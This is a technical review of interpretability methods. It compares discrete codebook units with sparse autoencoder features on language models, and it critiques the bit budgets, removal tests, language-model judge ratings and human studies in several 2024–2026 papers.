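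But when a prompt left the answer open between two days, the hidden state stayed close to the line from the circle's centre to one of those days and moved towards the centre. For days two apart, its average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius. This distance therefore tracks uncertainty, which an on-or-off code for "Monday" would discard and a sparse feature could keep as a lower strength. The experiment only measured the hidden states, so it doesn't show that later layers use the distance.

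The surrounding text also shifts the hidden states for all seven days together. In web text, hidden states for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, which is not much less than the distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. The seven clusters became distinct only when Gupta and colleagues put each day after the same text and subtracted the average of the seven hidden states. A codebook that chooses one code by comparing whole vectors could therefore give Monday different codes in different contexts.

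Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays may be unusually likely to look discrete because there are only seven. Colour would be a harder test of whether concepts are represented as discrete points.

### Comparing units at equal budgets

Eight sparse features carry more information than eight codes, because each feature also has a strength. A fair comparison therefore has to count bits. Choosing *k* codes from a codebook of *C* passes on at most this many:

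log₂(*C* choose *k*)

The table gives values for 10,000 units, with Tamkin and colleagues' own figures for one, eight and 100 codes.

| What is active | Maximum bits |
|---|---|
| 1 code | 14 |
| 8 codes | 91 |
| 14 codes | 150 |
| 8 sparse features with 8-bit strengths | 155 |
| 100 codes | 804 |

Specifying which eight features are active takes 91 bits, and their strengths take another 64. A study that compares the eight features with eight codes therefore gives the features 70% more bits. The study could compensate by allowing about 14 codes, or by keeping eight codes and enlarging the codebook 256-fold, to 2.56 million entries, because an 8-bit strength has 256 levels.

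In the Wikipedia model, each attention codebook can pass 91 bits. It replaces the output of one head, which has 64 numbers and would take 256 bits at four bits per number. The layer's 16 codebooks can together pass 1,456 bits, over a third of the 4,096 bits that the layer's 1,024 numbers would take at the same precision. This is a real restriction, but a milder one than Tamkin and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare the 91 bits from a single codebook with the full 4,096, which gives about 2%.

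These are upper limits, and codebooks may pass on much less. The first MLP codebook for the 100-state machine has 10,000 codes but only 11 active ones, so it can carry at most 3.5 bits. It carries less than that if the network uses a few of the active codes most of the time.

### Description length as a common scale

Counting bits alone would favour a codebook that sends almost nothing. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, add a requirement about accuracy. They imagine sending someone a set of hidden states in two parts: the active features and their strengths for each token, and the decoder that turns these back into approximate hidden states. They then ask how many bits the message takes if the error has to stay below an agreed limit. The method with the shortest message wins. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with enough data the first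 part makes up nearly all of the message. For an SAE with *D* features, of which *L*₀ are active with *B*-bit strengths, they give an upper limit on that part for each token:

description length ≲ *L*₀(*B* + log₂ *D*)

An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, needs about 1,405 bits per token if each active feature's strength takes seven bits. Sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a code could give every possible sequence of 128 tokens its own entry and send only the entry's number. Ayonrinde and colleagues put this at 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006, and they seem to have multiplied its two terms instead of adding them. The SAE's message is still the shortest, but the comparison favors the SAE because it reconstructs only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods are exact.

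Description length can also show when splitting a concept is wasteful. Suppose that concepts A and B are each present on 10% of tokens, independently. Two features, one for each concept, take 0.938 bits per token. Three features, for "only A", "only B" and "both", take 0.954 bits, even though fewer are active on average (0.19 against 0.20). A method that rewards only sparsity would therefore choose the three features, although the two have a shorter description. If A and B occur together on 8% of tokens instead of 1%, the three features take only 0.685 bits and are the better choice.

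In a test on handwritten digits, the SAE that gave the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had features that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had features that looked like small fragments.

This seems a sensible way to compare codes with sparse features, but it leaves out the main problem with combinations, which is how many names a person has to learn. Ten evenly split yes-or-no answers take ten bits, and so does choosing one of 1,024 codes, but a person has to learn only ten names for the answers and 1,024 for the codes. The codebook's decoder also takes more bits to send, but this hardly matters over a billion tokens. If each code is a vector of 768 eight-bit numbers, all 1,024 codes take about 6.3 million bits, or less than 0.01 bits per token.

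### Units between points and directions

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to look for units that combine an on-or-off choice with a graded value. It groups directions into blocks. Each block is either active or inactive, like a code, but an active block also has a position along several directions. The description length is the total number of bits needed to specify which blocks are active, give their positions, correct the remaining error and send the dictionary.

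Grouping directions into blocks saves bits because one choice covers several directions. Choosing eight of 10,000 blocks takes 91 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing the same 24 directions separately from 30,000 would take about 278 bits. In DINOv3, a vision model, descriptions were shortest with two to four directions per block. The result might be different for a language model.

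*From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models, dividing the space of hidden states into regions and giving each region its own directions of variation. On artificial data where several concepts add together, Fel and colleagues found that this method recovered 38% of the variance in each concept, compared with 93–97% for blocks. The method models each hidden state as coming from one region, so it represents combinations of concepts poorly, as does a codebook that chooses one code. Adding up the regions' contributions instead raised the figure to 88%.

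### Why the shortest description may be hard to read

A short, accurate description can still mix concepts. Suppose a text about cooking mentions salt and pepper together on 80 of 100 tokens, only salt on ten and only pepper on ten, and the description can use just one on-or-off unit. A unit for salt misses all 90 mentions of pepper. A unit for "salt and pepper" is more accurate because it makes only 20 errors, one on each token that mentions just one of the two.

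In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove more generally that when the best SAE for a given number of active features mixes concepts, an SAE with one concept per feature must use more active features or have more error. The increase depends on how often concepts occur together. Their detailed calculations assume that concepts are at right angles and either present or absent, so the calculations should apply to codes at least as well as to real SAEs.

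They also worked out how a valid measure of mixing should behave as SAEs become sparser or more accurate, then tested whether existing measures behave that way on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. No widely used measure clearly passed, and naming scores from language models did worse than much simpler measures. So adding a naming score to description length may not reliably identify the units that mix concepts.

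*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that SAEs give short descriptions of hidden states, but researchers ultimately want short descriptions of the computation that turns one hidden state into the next. Describing the computation would put single-code codebooks at a disadvantage that message length doesn't measure. A rule such as "French text makes French words more likely" takes one line if there is a feature for French. If each of 1,024 codes stands for one combination of ten yes-or-no concepts, including French, the same rule has to cover 512 codes.

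## Codes and sparse features compared on the same models

Only two published studies seem to compare codes with sparse features on the same language models, and the same four researchers wrote both. In each study, they fit a codebook of 400 codes to a frozen text classifier. They then remove a code or sparse feature from a hidden state and measure how much the predicted category changes. Removing a code usually has more effect than removing sparse features, but some of this difference probably comes from how they are removed. The researchers also don't check whether a description of a code or feature predicts when it is active.

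Both studies use ERASER film reviews (positive or negative), Jigsaw comments (toxic or not) and AG News stories (world, sport, business, or science and technology). BERT and RoBERTa, two small models that read a whole text at once, were trained further on each task. Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 3B, which write text one token at a time, were only prompted for the category.

### Codes that predict a later layer

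In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues describe CLVQ-VAE, which replaces the hidden states of one layer with codes and uses the codes to predict the hidden states of a later layer. For example, it can use codes from layer 8 of BERT to predict the hidden states of layer 12. Nearby layers hold many of the same features because they share the residual stream, and the team hopes that predicting across layers will merge the duplicate features.

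The encoder changes each hidden state *x* only partly before the codebook sees it:

*z* = (1 − *α*)*x* + *α* LN(*Wx* + *b*)

LN is layer norm, and *α* is a learned parameter capped at 0.5. In one run on RoBERTa, *α* started near 0.28 and ended near 0.45.

The codebook then replaces *z* with the nearest of its 400 codes. The codes start as k-means cluster centres and move towards a running average of the vectors assigned to them. During training, the method picks at random among the five nearest codes, favouring closer ones, so that more codes get used. Usage is still uneven. On RoBERTa with film reviews, it was only as varied as if 139 codes were used equally often, and tripling the codebook to 1,200 codes raised this number only to 185.

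The decoder, a six-layer transformer, predicts the later layer from the sequence of codes and the encoder's continuous outputs. Because information can bypass the codes, an accurate prediction doesn't show that the codes carry it. When Garg and colleagues removed the continuous outputs in nine combinations of model and dataset, the codes became more alike in eight, and removing a code had less effect in seven. These results favor keeping the continuous outputs, though doing so makes the codes harder to interpret as a summary of the hidden state.

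### The removal test

To score a unit, the team estimates which token contributed most to the model's prediction and looks up that token's code. They then remove the code's direction from a vector that represents the whole text. This vector is the hidden state of a special classification token in BERT and RoBERTa, and the average over all tokens in the other two models. A small neural network, trained beforehand to predict a text's label from unedited vectors, then classifies the edited one. A larger drop in its accuracy gives the unit a better score.

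The team tested the SAEs the same way, except that it removed the encoder vectors of the ten strongest features on the chosen token. Each model and dataset had two SAEs, one that reconstructs the same layer and one that predicts the later layer. The other baseline was hierarchical clustering, which starts with each token's hidden state in its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters until 400 remain.

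Removing CLVQ-VAE codes left the lowest accuracy in five of the twelve combinations, compared with three for clustering, two for a single-layer codebook and two for the SAEs. It lowered accuracy more than removing cross-layer SAE features did in ten of the twelve. CLVQ-VAE trailed by the most on BERT with AG News, where removing SAE features from a single layer cut accuracy by 64.4%, compared with 13.0% for removing a CLVQ-VAE code. The table averages these relative drops over the three datasets and the two models of each type.

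| Unit removed | BERT and RoBERTa | Llama and Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster centre | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| Code, single layer | 34.6% | 16.7% |
| Code, across layers | 46.5% | 16.0% |
| Ten SAE features, single layer | 38.5% | 0.5% |
| Ten SAE features, across layers | 35.1% | 0.2% |

The SAEs do about as well as the single-layer codes on BERT and RoBERTa. They do worse overall because removing their features has almost no effect in Llama and Qwen.

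Garg and colleagues attribute this result to feature splitting, which would leave each feature with only a small part of a concept. If so, removing more features should have a larger effect, but on Llama and Qwen, removing ten had hardly more effect than removing one. Removing features from a second SAE design, which keeps 32 features active per token, cut Qwen's accuracy on Jigsaw by 16.4% but had almost no effect in the other five cases.

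The SAEs may also have been poor, because the team trained them on the activations from each task, and the training sets contain only 9,000 to 16,000 texts. A codebook with 400 entries needs far less data than the SAE for Llama, which has 65,536 features, about four for every AG News story in its training set.

### How much of the vector disappears

The pattern in the table has another possible explanation. Cluster centres and codes are roughly averages of similar hidden states, so they tend to point in the same direction as the states they represent. An SAE's encoder vector detects one feature, and it may be nearly at right angles to the hidden state as a whole.

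This matters because the amount removed depends on the angle between the direction and the hidden state. If their cosine is *c*, removing the direction leaves √(1 − *c*²) of the state's length, which is 44% when *c* is 0.9 and 95% when *c* is 0.3. Removing an average of similar states could therefore take away much of a state's length whether or not the average represents a concept.

Neither study reports the cosine between the removed direction and the hidden state. It may be lower than expected for a plain average, because the codes are averages of encoder outputs, not of hidden states. But Garg and colleagues do report that the average cosine between two codes on Qwen is about 0.7. If the codes share one component and are otherwise unrelated, each has a cosine of about √0.7, or 0.84, with that component. A vector averaged over a whole text probably lies close to the shared component too,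 so removing any code might leave only about 55% of that vector's length.

In one of two controls, the team removed a random direction, which hardly tests this explanation. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the hidden state, so removing it leaves 99.9% of the state's length. Even this small change lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews from 87.8% to 81.9%, which suggests that the classifier was fragile. The study's headline result, a 93% drop, comes from the same model and dataset.

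The other control is much more informative. For each text, the team removed five other codes used elsewhere, one at a time, and averaged the results. The last column below divides the average drop in accuracy from removing these codes by the drop from removing the text's own code.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy before | Own code removed | Another code removed | Other drop ÷ own drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
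| RoBERTa, ERASER | 87.8% | 5.9% | 62.0% | 32% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 91.2% | 61.3% | 88.9% | 8% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 72.8% | 9.9% | 28.6% | 70% |
| BERT, ERASER | 82.5% | 53.1% | 77.6% | 16% |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 90.0% | 73.7% | 86.1% | 24% |
| BERT, AG News | 74.6% | 64.9% | 73.7% | 10% |
| Qwen, ERASER | 87.3% | 61.1% | 70.6% | 64% |
| Qwen, Jigsaw | 83.1% | 58.1% | 65.2% | 72% |
| Qwen, AG News | 88.8% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 130% |

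Most of the effect on BERT depends on removing the right code, but on Qwen, removing any code causes most of the damage. On AG News, removing a code from elsewhere damages Qwen more than removing the text's own code. Qwen is also one of the two models on which the codes beat the SAEs most consistently. The team didn't report this control for Llama.

Removing the text's own code did more damage than removing another code in eight of the nine cases, and Garg and colleagues conclude from this that the effect is specific to the concept. That doesn't quite follow, because they favoured comparison codes far from the text's own code. Such codes probably have a lower cosine with the hidden state, so removing them would take away less of it.

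A better control would remove a direction that is random except for having the right cosine:

*w* = *c* *ĥ* + √(1 − *c*²) *u*

*ĥ* is the hidden state scaled to length 1, and *u* is a random unit vector orthogonal to it. Removing *w* shortens the hidden state exactly as much as removing a code with cosine *c*. If removing the code still did far more damage, its particular direction would have to matter. This control adds one line to the program, and it would work equally well for a set of SAE features if it removed a subspace of the same size.

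### Why accuracy falls below chance

The 5.9% accuracy in the table is also strange, because it is far below chance. Film reviews have only two labels, so a classifier that lost all information about sentiment would be right about half the time. Reversing this classifier's answers would make it right about 94% of the time, so the vector still contains information about sentiment, which removing the code seems to have reversed.

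To see how this can happen, suppose every hidden state has a large first number that all texts share and a second number for sentiment. A positive review is (10, 1), and the code for its most positive word is (10, 2). Removing the code's direction from the review leaves about (0.19, −0.96), which looks negative. The large shared number mostly determines how much of the code is subtracted. Here that is nearly the whole code, which contains nearly twice as much positive sentiment as the review had.

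Removing a pure sentiment direction, (0, 1), would give (10, 0), and accuracy would fall to about 50%. The test ranks lower accuracy as better, so a direction that isolates sentiment perfectly would score worse than the mixed code, even though it is better for anyone who wants units that each stand for one thing.

The code also differs from text to text, so removing it can add information. A neutral review at (10, 0) would move to about (0.38, −1.92) after removing the same code, and the strong negative reading would come entirely from the choice of code. Something like this may have happened at layer 4 of RoBERTa, where the classifier classified only 53.7% of the film reviews correctly before the team removed any codes and 70.7% afterwards. Garg and colleagues suggest that removing the codes got rid of noise. But the method picks each code using the token that mattered most to the model's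 final prediction, so the choice of code may carry information about the label.

Removing one fixed code from every text would avoid the problem. It would also let researchers ask the more useful question of whether a code named after a topic affects texts on that topic more than other texts.

Finally, the edited vector goes to a separate classifier and never returns to the language model, so the test can't show whether later layers use the code's direction.

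### A simpler codebook, and how close k-means comes

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method, VQLC, which works on a model's last layer. A small encoder network maps each hidden state to a vector of the same size, the codebook replaces this vector with the nearest of 400 codes, and a decoder rebuilds the original hidden state from the code alone. If a code goes unused for 100 training steps, the method moves it to a vector that the codebook represents badly. After training, each code's direction is the average of the encoder outputs assigned to it.

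The removal test is better than the one for CLVQ-VAE in one way, because it uses the model's own output. The study removes the code's direction from the hidden state that produces the answer (the classification token, or the last token of the prompt) and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. But the code belongs to the same hidden state that is edited, so a high cosine between the two is even more likely. The study doesn't control for the size of the edit.

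It includes a k-means baseline, which CLVQ-VAE lacked. K-means also assigns each hidden state one of 400 vectors, but without an encoder or a decoder. The table shows the average change in confidence over the three datasets.

| Model | VQLC | K-means | Hierarchical clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.562 | 0.567 | 0.562 |
| BERT | 0.574 | 0.498 | 0.577 |
| Llama | 0.070 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
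| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.142 |

Over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, VQLC averaged 0.339 and k-means 0.308. Two thirds of this gap comes from one combination, BERT with AG News, where k-means scored 0.504 and the other two methods about 0.75. K-means did better than VQLC in five of the twelve combinations.

Grouping similar hidden states and averaging them achieves most of what VQLC does on this test, without training a bottleneck. The exception is Llama, where VQLC has a larger effect than k-means on every dataset, though all the effects are small. The k-means baseline may also be at a slight disadvantage. Ordinary k-means forms clusters by distance, but the team assigned test tokens to them by cosine similarity, so some tokens may have ended up in a different cluster from the one k-means would have chosen.

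How VQLC is set up matters about as much as the choice between VQLC and k-means. On Qwen with AG News, VQLC scored 0.226 when its codes started at random values, compared with 0.195 for the default version and 0.203 for k-means.

VQLC's clearer advantage over clustering is that it uses less memory. Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of tokens, about 20 billion pairs for 200,000 tokens. It used 229 GB of memory at that size and failed on larger sets. With 500,000 tokens, VQLC took nine minutes and used 2.5 GB. K-means took seven minutes but used 17.5 GB, because the version tested processes all the tokens at once. VQLC processes them in small batches, as some other versions of k-means do.

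### VQLC against sparse features

For the SAE comparison, Yu and colleagues used two newer models, Qwen3.5 2B and Gemma 3 4B, for which other teams had already published SAEs. In the main test, they kept only the strongest feature on each token, grouped the tokens that had the same strongest feature, and averaged the hidden states in each group. They then removed the direction of this average instead of the feature's own direction.

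On Qwen, VQLC beat the SAE on all three datasets, with a confidence change of 0.444 against 0.338 on AG News, 0.296 against 0.058 on ERASER and 0.304 against 0.093 on Jigsaw. But the procedure turns the SAE into a codebook by keeping only the strongest feature for each token. It discards that feature's strength and doesn't use the directions that the SAE learned. The result therefore shows that VQLC's groups of tokens suit these tasks better than groups formed by the strongest SAE feature, but it is only weak evidence about sparse features as people normally use them. Yu and colleagues call the comparison complementary and don't treat SAEs as a baseline.

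They also ran a test closer to normal use. They set the strongest feature, or the strongest five, to zero, decoded the result into a hidden state and let the model continue. The table gives the change in confidence for both tests.

| Model and dataset | VQLC code | Average for strongest feature | One feature set to zero | Five features set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AG News | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.030 | 0.207 |
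| Qwen, ERASER | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| Qwen, Jigsaw | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.327 |
| Gemma, AG News | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.197 | 0.229 |
| Gemma, ERASER | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Gemma, Jigsaw | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.024 |

Used this way, the features do better than VQLC on Gemma with AG News, where a single feature is enough. On Jigsaw, five features change Qwen's confidence slightly more than VQLC does, but they change the predicted label on only 28% of the comments, compared with 57% for VQLC. VQLC does better in the other four rows.

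The two kinds of removal are hard to compare because setting a feature to zero subtracts only that feature's contribution, while projection removes everything in the hidden state that lies along the code's direction. An SAE also reconstructs hidden states imperfectly, so if the team compared the edited reconstruction with the original hidden state, some of the change in the last two columns comes from reconstruction error.

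The training data probably favoured VQLC, because its codebook was trained on texts for the task in question, while the SAEs were trained on general text. The choice of tokens may have mattered even more, because the codebook's training set included at most 20 occurrences of any ordinary word but every occurrence of the token that the answer comes from. On AG News that gives 16,000 copies of what is probably the same word, since this token is "Answer:" in several of the paper's examples. A codebook trained on this mixture is likely to give "Answer:" different codes depending on the category the model is about to name. A general SAE's strongest feature on "Answer:" might only indicate that an answer comes next, whatever the story is about.

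### Predicting the label and naming the unit

Even a well-controlled removal test would measure only usefulness for one task. Both studies also have language models judge how well a unit explains the model's prediction, but this doesn't directly test nameability, because the judges didn't have to say what the unit responds to.

Garg and colleagues had four language models rate how well each unit supported a prediction, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The models were given the text, the predicted label and the unit's most frequent words or some example sentences. Codes from CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.890 and cross-layer SAE features averaged 1.800. With standard deviations of about 0.88, the gap is about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the ratings were roughly normal, a random code would get a higher rating than a random feature about 53% of the time. Both averages are below 2, the rating labelled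 "fair" in the models' instructions.

Some of the gap may come from the rating rule rather than from what the features mean. A unit with no training tokens assigned to it automatically got a rating of 1, and this seems more likely in an SAE with tens of thousands of features than in a codebook of 400 codes.

Based on the judges' average ratings, CLVQ-VAE won 66.7% of its head-to-head contests with other methods. The abstract describes this figure as the share of comparisons in which the judges ranked the codes first, but a method that always came second out of four would also win 66.7% of its contests. The judges agreed closely on Jigsaw but hardly at all on AG News.

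In the VQLC study, three language models ranked its codes against the two kinds of cluster, but not against sparse features. VQLC had the best average rank in eight of twelve combinations and beat k-means in ten. This is the best evidence that training a codebook gives more readable groups than k-means. However, the prompt includes a name for each method next to its explanation, so the judging wasn't blind unless the team used neutral labels.

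The rankings don't always agree with the removal test. On Llama with AG News, removing VQLC's code had nearly three times the effect of removing the k-means centre, but the judges preferred k-means, with an average rank of 1.19 against 2.08. Agreement among the judges was low, so this preference is uncertain.

The only human study compares CLVQ-VAE with hierarchical clustering, so it gives no evidence about SAEs. Fourteen people saw word clouds for 19 film reviews, but not the reviews themselves, and guessed whether the model had called each one positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time with word clouds from codes and 54% with those from clusters; chance was about 50%. The model had misclassified some of the reviews, so people couldn't do well just by working out the true sentiment.

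This is a real advantage for the codes, but the effective sample is smaller than 266 guesses per method. Participants mostly gave the same answers for the codes, so additional participants added little information. The difference is between four and five reviews out of 19.

A person can also infer the label from a word cloud without being able to say what the unit stands for. A cloud containing "dull", "script" and "Tuesday" might suggest a negative review even if nothing connects the three words. Conversely, a code for film directors would be very easy to name, but someone who saw only directors' names would have to guess whether the review was positive.

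Purity has the same limitation here, because Garg and colleagues label each token with the category of the whole text. For RoBERTa on film reviews, purity averages 0.69, against 0.50 for random assignment. The word "entertainment" gets one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. Negative reviews supply 91% of the first code's tokens, and positive reviews supply 97% of the second's. These codes carry information about sentiment, but the code for film directors would have a purity of about 0.5, the same as a code with no meaning.

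To compare descriptions of codes and SAE features directly, someone could have the same language model describe a random sample of each, then test the descriptions on new passages from the same texts. The hidden states, codebooks and SAEs needed for this already exist.

### Work by other groups

No independent group seems to have repeated either comparison. *TRACE* (2026) uses CLVQ-VAE's training scheme in a system that detects unsafe text and edits hidden states during generation. Its decoder predicts the later layer from the assigned codes, without the original design's continuous side channel, and an extra loss penalizes using only a few codes. The paper does not test whether these codes are easier to name than sparse features.

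*SplInterp (2025)* shows theoretically that SAEs generalise k-means by letting the output vary within each region of the space. The researchers also trained TopK SAEs on 100 points in two dimensions, drawn from three clusters. The SAEs consistently reconstructed the points more accurately than k-means, but did worse than a version of k-means that also records how far each point lies along its cluster's main direction. The experiment measured reconstruction, where a graded strength is bound to help, and did not test how easily codes or features can be named.

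*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) extracts concept vectors from image models, including vision transformers, using methods that range from clustering to SAEs. It aims to fix a problem with naming these units, whichever method produced them. Attention in a vision transformer mixes information from distant parts of the image, so the patch where a unit is active may not show what activated it. A unit might be active on a patch of sky because of a bird elsewhere in the picture, and someone looking only at the patch would name the unit "sky".

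Kim and colleagues therefore trace each activation back to the pixels that contributed to it and use those pixels as the unit's label. The same approach could help label codes in text that are active near a concept instead of on it. It would also make the comparison between clusters and sparse features fairer, since both would get their labels from the same evidence.
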